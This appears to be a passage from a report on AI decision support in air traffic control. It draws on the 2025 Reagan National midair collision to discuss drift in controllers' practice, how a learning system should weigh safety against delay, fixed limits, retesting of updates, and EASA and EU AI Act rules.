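On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) presents the analysis by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents. In good weather, controllers at the airport kept helicopters and airliners apart mainly through visual separation, in which one pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and becomes responsible for avoiding it, with no minimum distance. Without it, controllers would have had to keep the aircraft 1.5 miles or 500 feet apart, often by making helicopters wait.

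Visual separation saved time and nearly always worked. Controllers came to approve it as early as possible. One Army instructor pilot told investigators that he sometimes answered before he had seen the other aircraft, if he knew it was far away. On the night of the accident, the helicopter crew twice reported having the traffic in sight, and the controller twice approved visual separation. The crew never realised they were about to collide. Homendy cites Vaughan and Rasmussen, and reports that long reliance on visual separation had led to "a drift in operating practices".

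Drift was only part of the cause. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists overreliance on visual separation "in order to promote efficient traffic flow" alongside other causes, including a helicopter route too close to a landing path, high workload in the tower and a crew flying above the route's maximum altitude.

Near misses had provided far more evidence than collisions could. Airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month. On two helicopter routes, they came within 500 feet about 5.6 times a month. An automated system produced 874 reports of possible risk in the area over three years, but the reviewers classified none as a near-collision.

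In their daily work, the controllers overwhelmingly chose visual separation, which reflected the routes and traffic they had to work with. Their proposals reflected what they thought was safe. After a near-collision in 2013, a working group of the tower's own controllers proposed moving or eliminating the helicopter route beside the airport, but management didn't adopt the idea. No learning software was involved, but software trained only on the daily choices would have treated the controllers' response to pressure as a preference for visual separation.

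The tower's operations manager testified that controllers would "just make it work". Vaughan quotes controllers asking a similar question, "How can we make this work here?", as an example of their skill. The same habit can be a sign of expertise or of a shrinking safety margin, and a record of controllers' choices doesn't show which it is.

### Whose priorities should count

Even careful, consistent controllers can disagree about the trade-off. Suppose five controllers have weights of 50,000, 100,000, 200,000, 400,000 and 3 million, and all but the last prefer B to C. A system that used the average weight, 750,000, would recommend C, so one very cautious controller would decide for everyone. Using the median, 200,000, would give B, but the median would be the same if that controller's weight were only 400,000. Before choosing a formula, the centre should ask why this controller is so cautious,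 because the others may have missed a danger.

The argument for adapting to individual controllers is that they answer for the decision and can check advice faster if it resembles their own plan. This is a good reason to adapt the style of advice, such as which aircraft turns when two resolutions are equally safe and quick, but a poor reason to adapt how much weight the system gives to safety. Passengers can't choose their controller, and a flight's standard of protection shouldn't depend on who is on shift.

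A group's shared practice evens out individual quirks and includes knowledge that isn't in any manual, but it can also include bad habits. At Reagan National, for example, both helicopter crews and controllers treated early requests for visual separation as normal.

The organisation is the natural body to decide how to weigh safety against efficiency, because it can see accident and delay rates across many sectors and answers to regulators and the public. But it is also a source of the pressure for efficiency. In 2023, the facility that handled approaches to Reagan National asked for a lower arrival rate. Its manager told investigators that the request had gone no further because it was "too political". Controllers therefore need a way to challenge the organisation's decision, and an outside regulator needs to set a minimum standard on behalf of passengers, who have no say in the decision.

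### Limits that feedback cannot move

Designers can prevent feedback from changing some values, including the minimum separation, the highest acceptable risk and the range within which the weight may vary. If the weight could not fall below 100,000, habitual acceptance could not have led the system to recommend A. The range also needs an upper limit, because a system that can only become more cautious will keep adding delay.

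Fixed limits are not enough if the system can revise its own risk estimates. Suppose the limit is 2 in 10,000, which excludes B, estimated at 3 in 10,000. After several months without an incident, the system lowers its estimate for B to 2 in 10,000. B now meets the limit, although it is as risky as before.

The system should therefore treat facts and priorities separately. Its risk estimates should change only in response to measurements, such as how far apart aircraft actually passed, and never because controllers accepted its advice. The weight should change only when the people responsible for it decide to change it, so a complaint that the system causes too much delay should go to them.

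### Reviewing and retesting each update

A system can collect feedback continuously while engineers hold its current version fixed. They can prepare an update and run both versions on recorded conflicts to see which recommendations differ.

The test set needs many conflicts in which the best options score almost equally. If an update lowers the weight from 200,000 to 100,000, B remains the best resolution in the two-aircraft example, so replaying that conflict would show no change. In the earlier choice between E and F, the recommendation would change from F to E, which has five times the risk. Reviewers also need to know how many of the changed recommendations add risk.

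They should also record why they approved an update. The tower at Reagan National had stopped requiring supervisors to log why they had one controller handle both helicopters and airliners, as one did on the night of the collision. According to Homendy, the NTSB concluded that dropping the requirement made supervisors less likely to consider the risk.

Replays show what has changed, but experts still have to judge whether the new version is good enough. The exams that Carvell and colleagues adapted from British controller training show how this could work. The agents could practise on about 30 exercises, but the exam exercises stayed hidden, as they do for human trainees. Instructors had to give written reasons for their grades, which the developers used to revise one agent, Hawk. In the first round, the assessor noted three cases of aircraft missing the altitude agreed with a neighbouring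 sector, but in the second, every aircraft reached it. The developers had also changed Hawk to identify conflicts earlier, and its planning grade improved.

Hawk learned from experts, but people decided what to change, and the agent then had to retake the whole exam. It still failed, because a candidate must be satisfactory in every area and its safety grade had not improved. A weighted total might have let better planning make up for weak safety.

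The approach has limits. Both rounds used three exercises, and if these were the same three, the developers had already read detailed reports on how Hawk handled them. A regularly updated system would need new exercises for each update. The exam also leaves out communication and human factors, and it tests agents that control traffic by themselves. For a decision-support system, instructors would have to test controllers working with the new version, including whether they notice when its advice is wrong. This testing would take too much expert time to repeat every night, which is another reason to release updates in occasional batches.

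### What aviation rules say about learning in service

European guidance has so far mostly avoided systems that keep learning in service. EASA's 2024 concept paper covers models that developers train in advance and freeze before approval, and excludes those that keep learning. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out EASA's plan for AI rules, bases the work on that paper.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in service to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Operators who habitually accept B could create this kind of feedback loop. The article affects aviation only through the rules that EASA is still drafting in response to the Act.

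A developer can still use feedback from service to improve a frozen model, by training a new version separately and submitting it as a change. In its September 2026 paper, EASA says developers should provide evidence of configuration control, which means keeping track of exactly which version is in use. It also suggests that authorities ask how developers will detect falling performance and data drift, where the conditions a system meets move away from those it was trained on.

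Such monitoring could miss a gradual change in priorities. A system that recommends slightly smaller gaps after every update may predict those gaps as accurately as ever, so its measured performance wouldn't fall. To catch the change, someone would also have to track the weight and the system's average recommended separation, and compare both with those of the version the regulator first approved.
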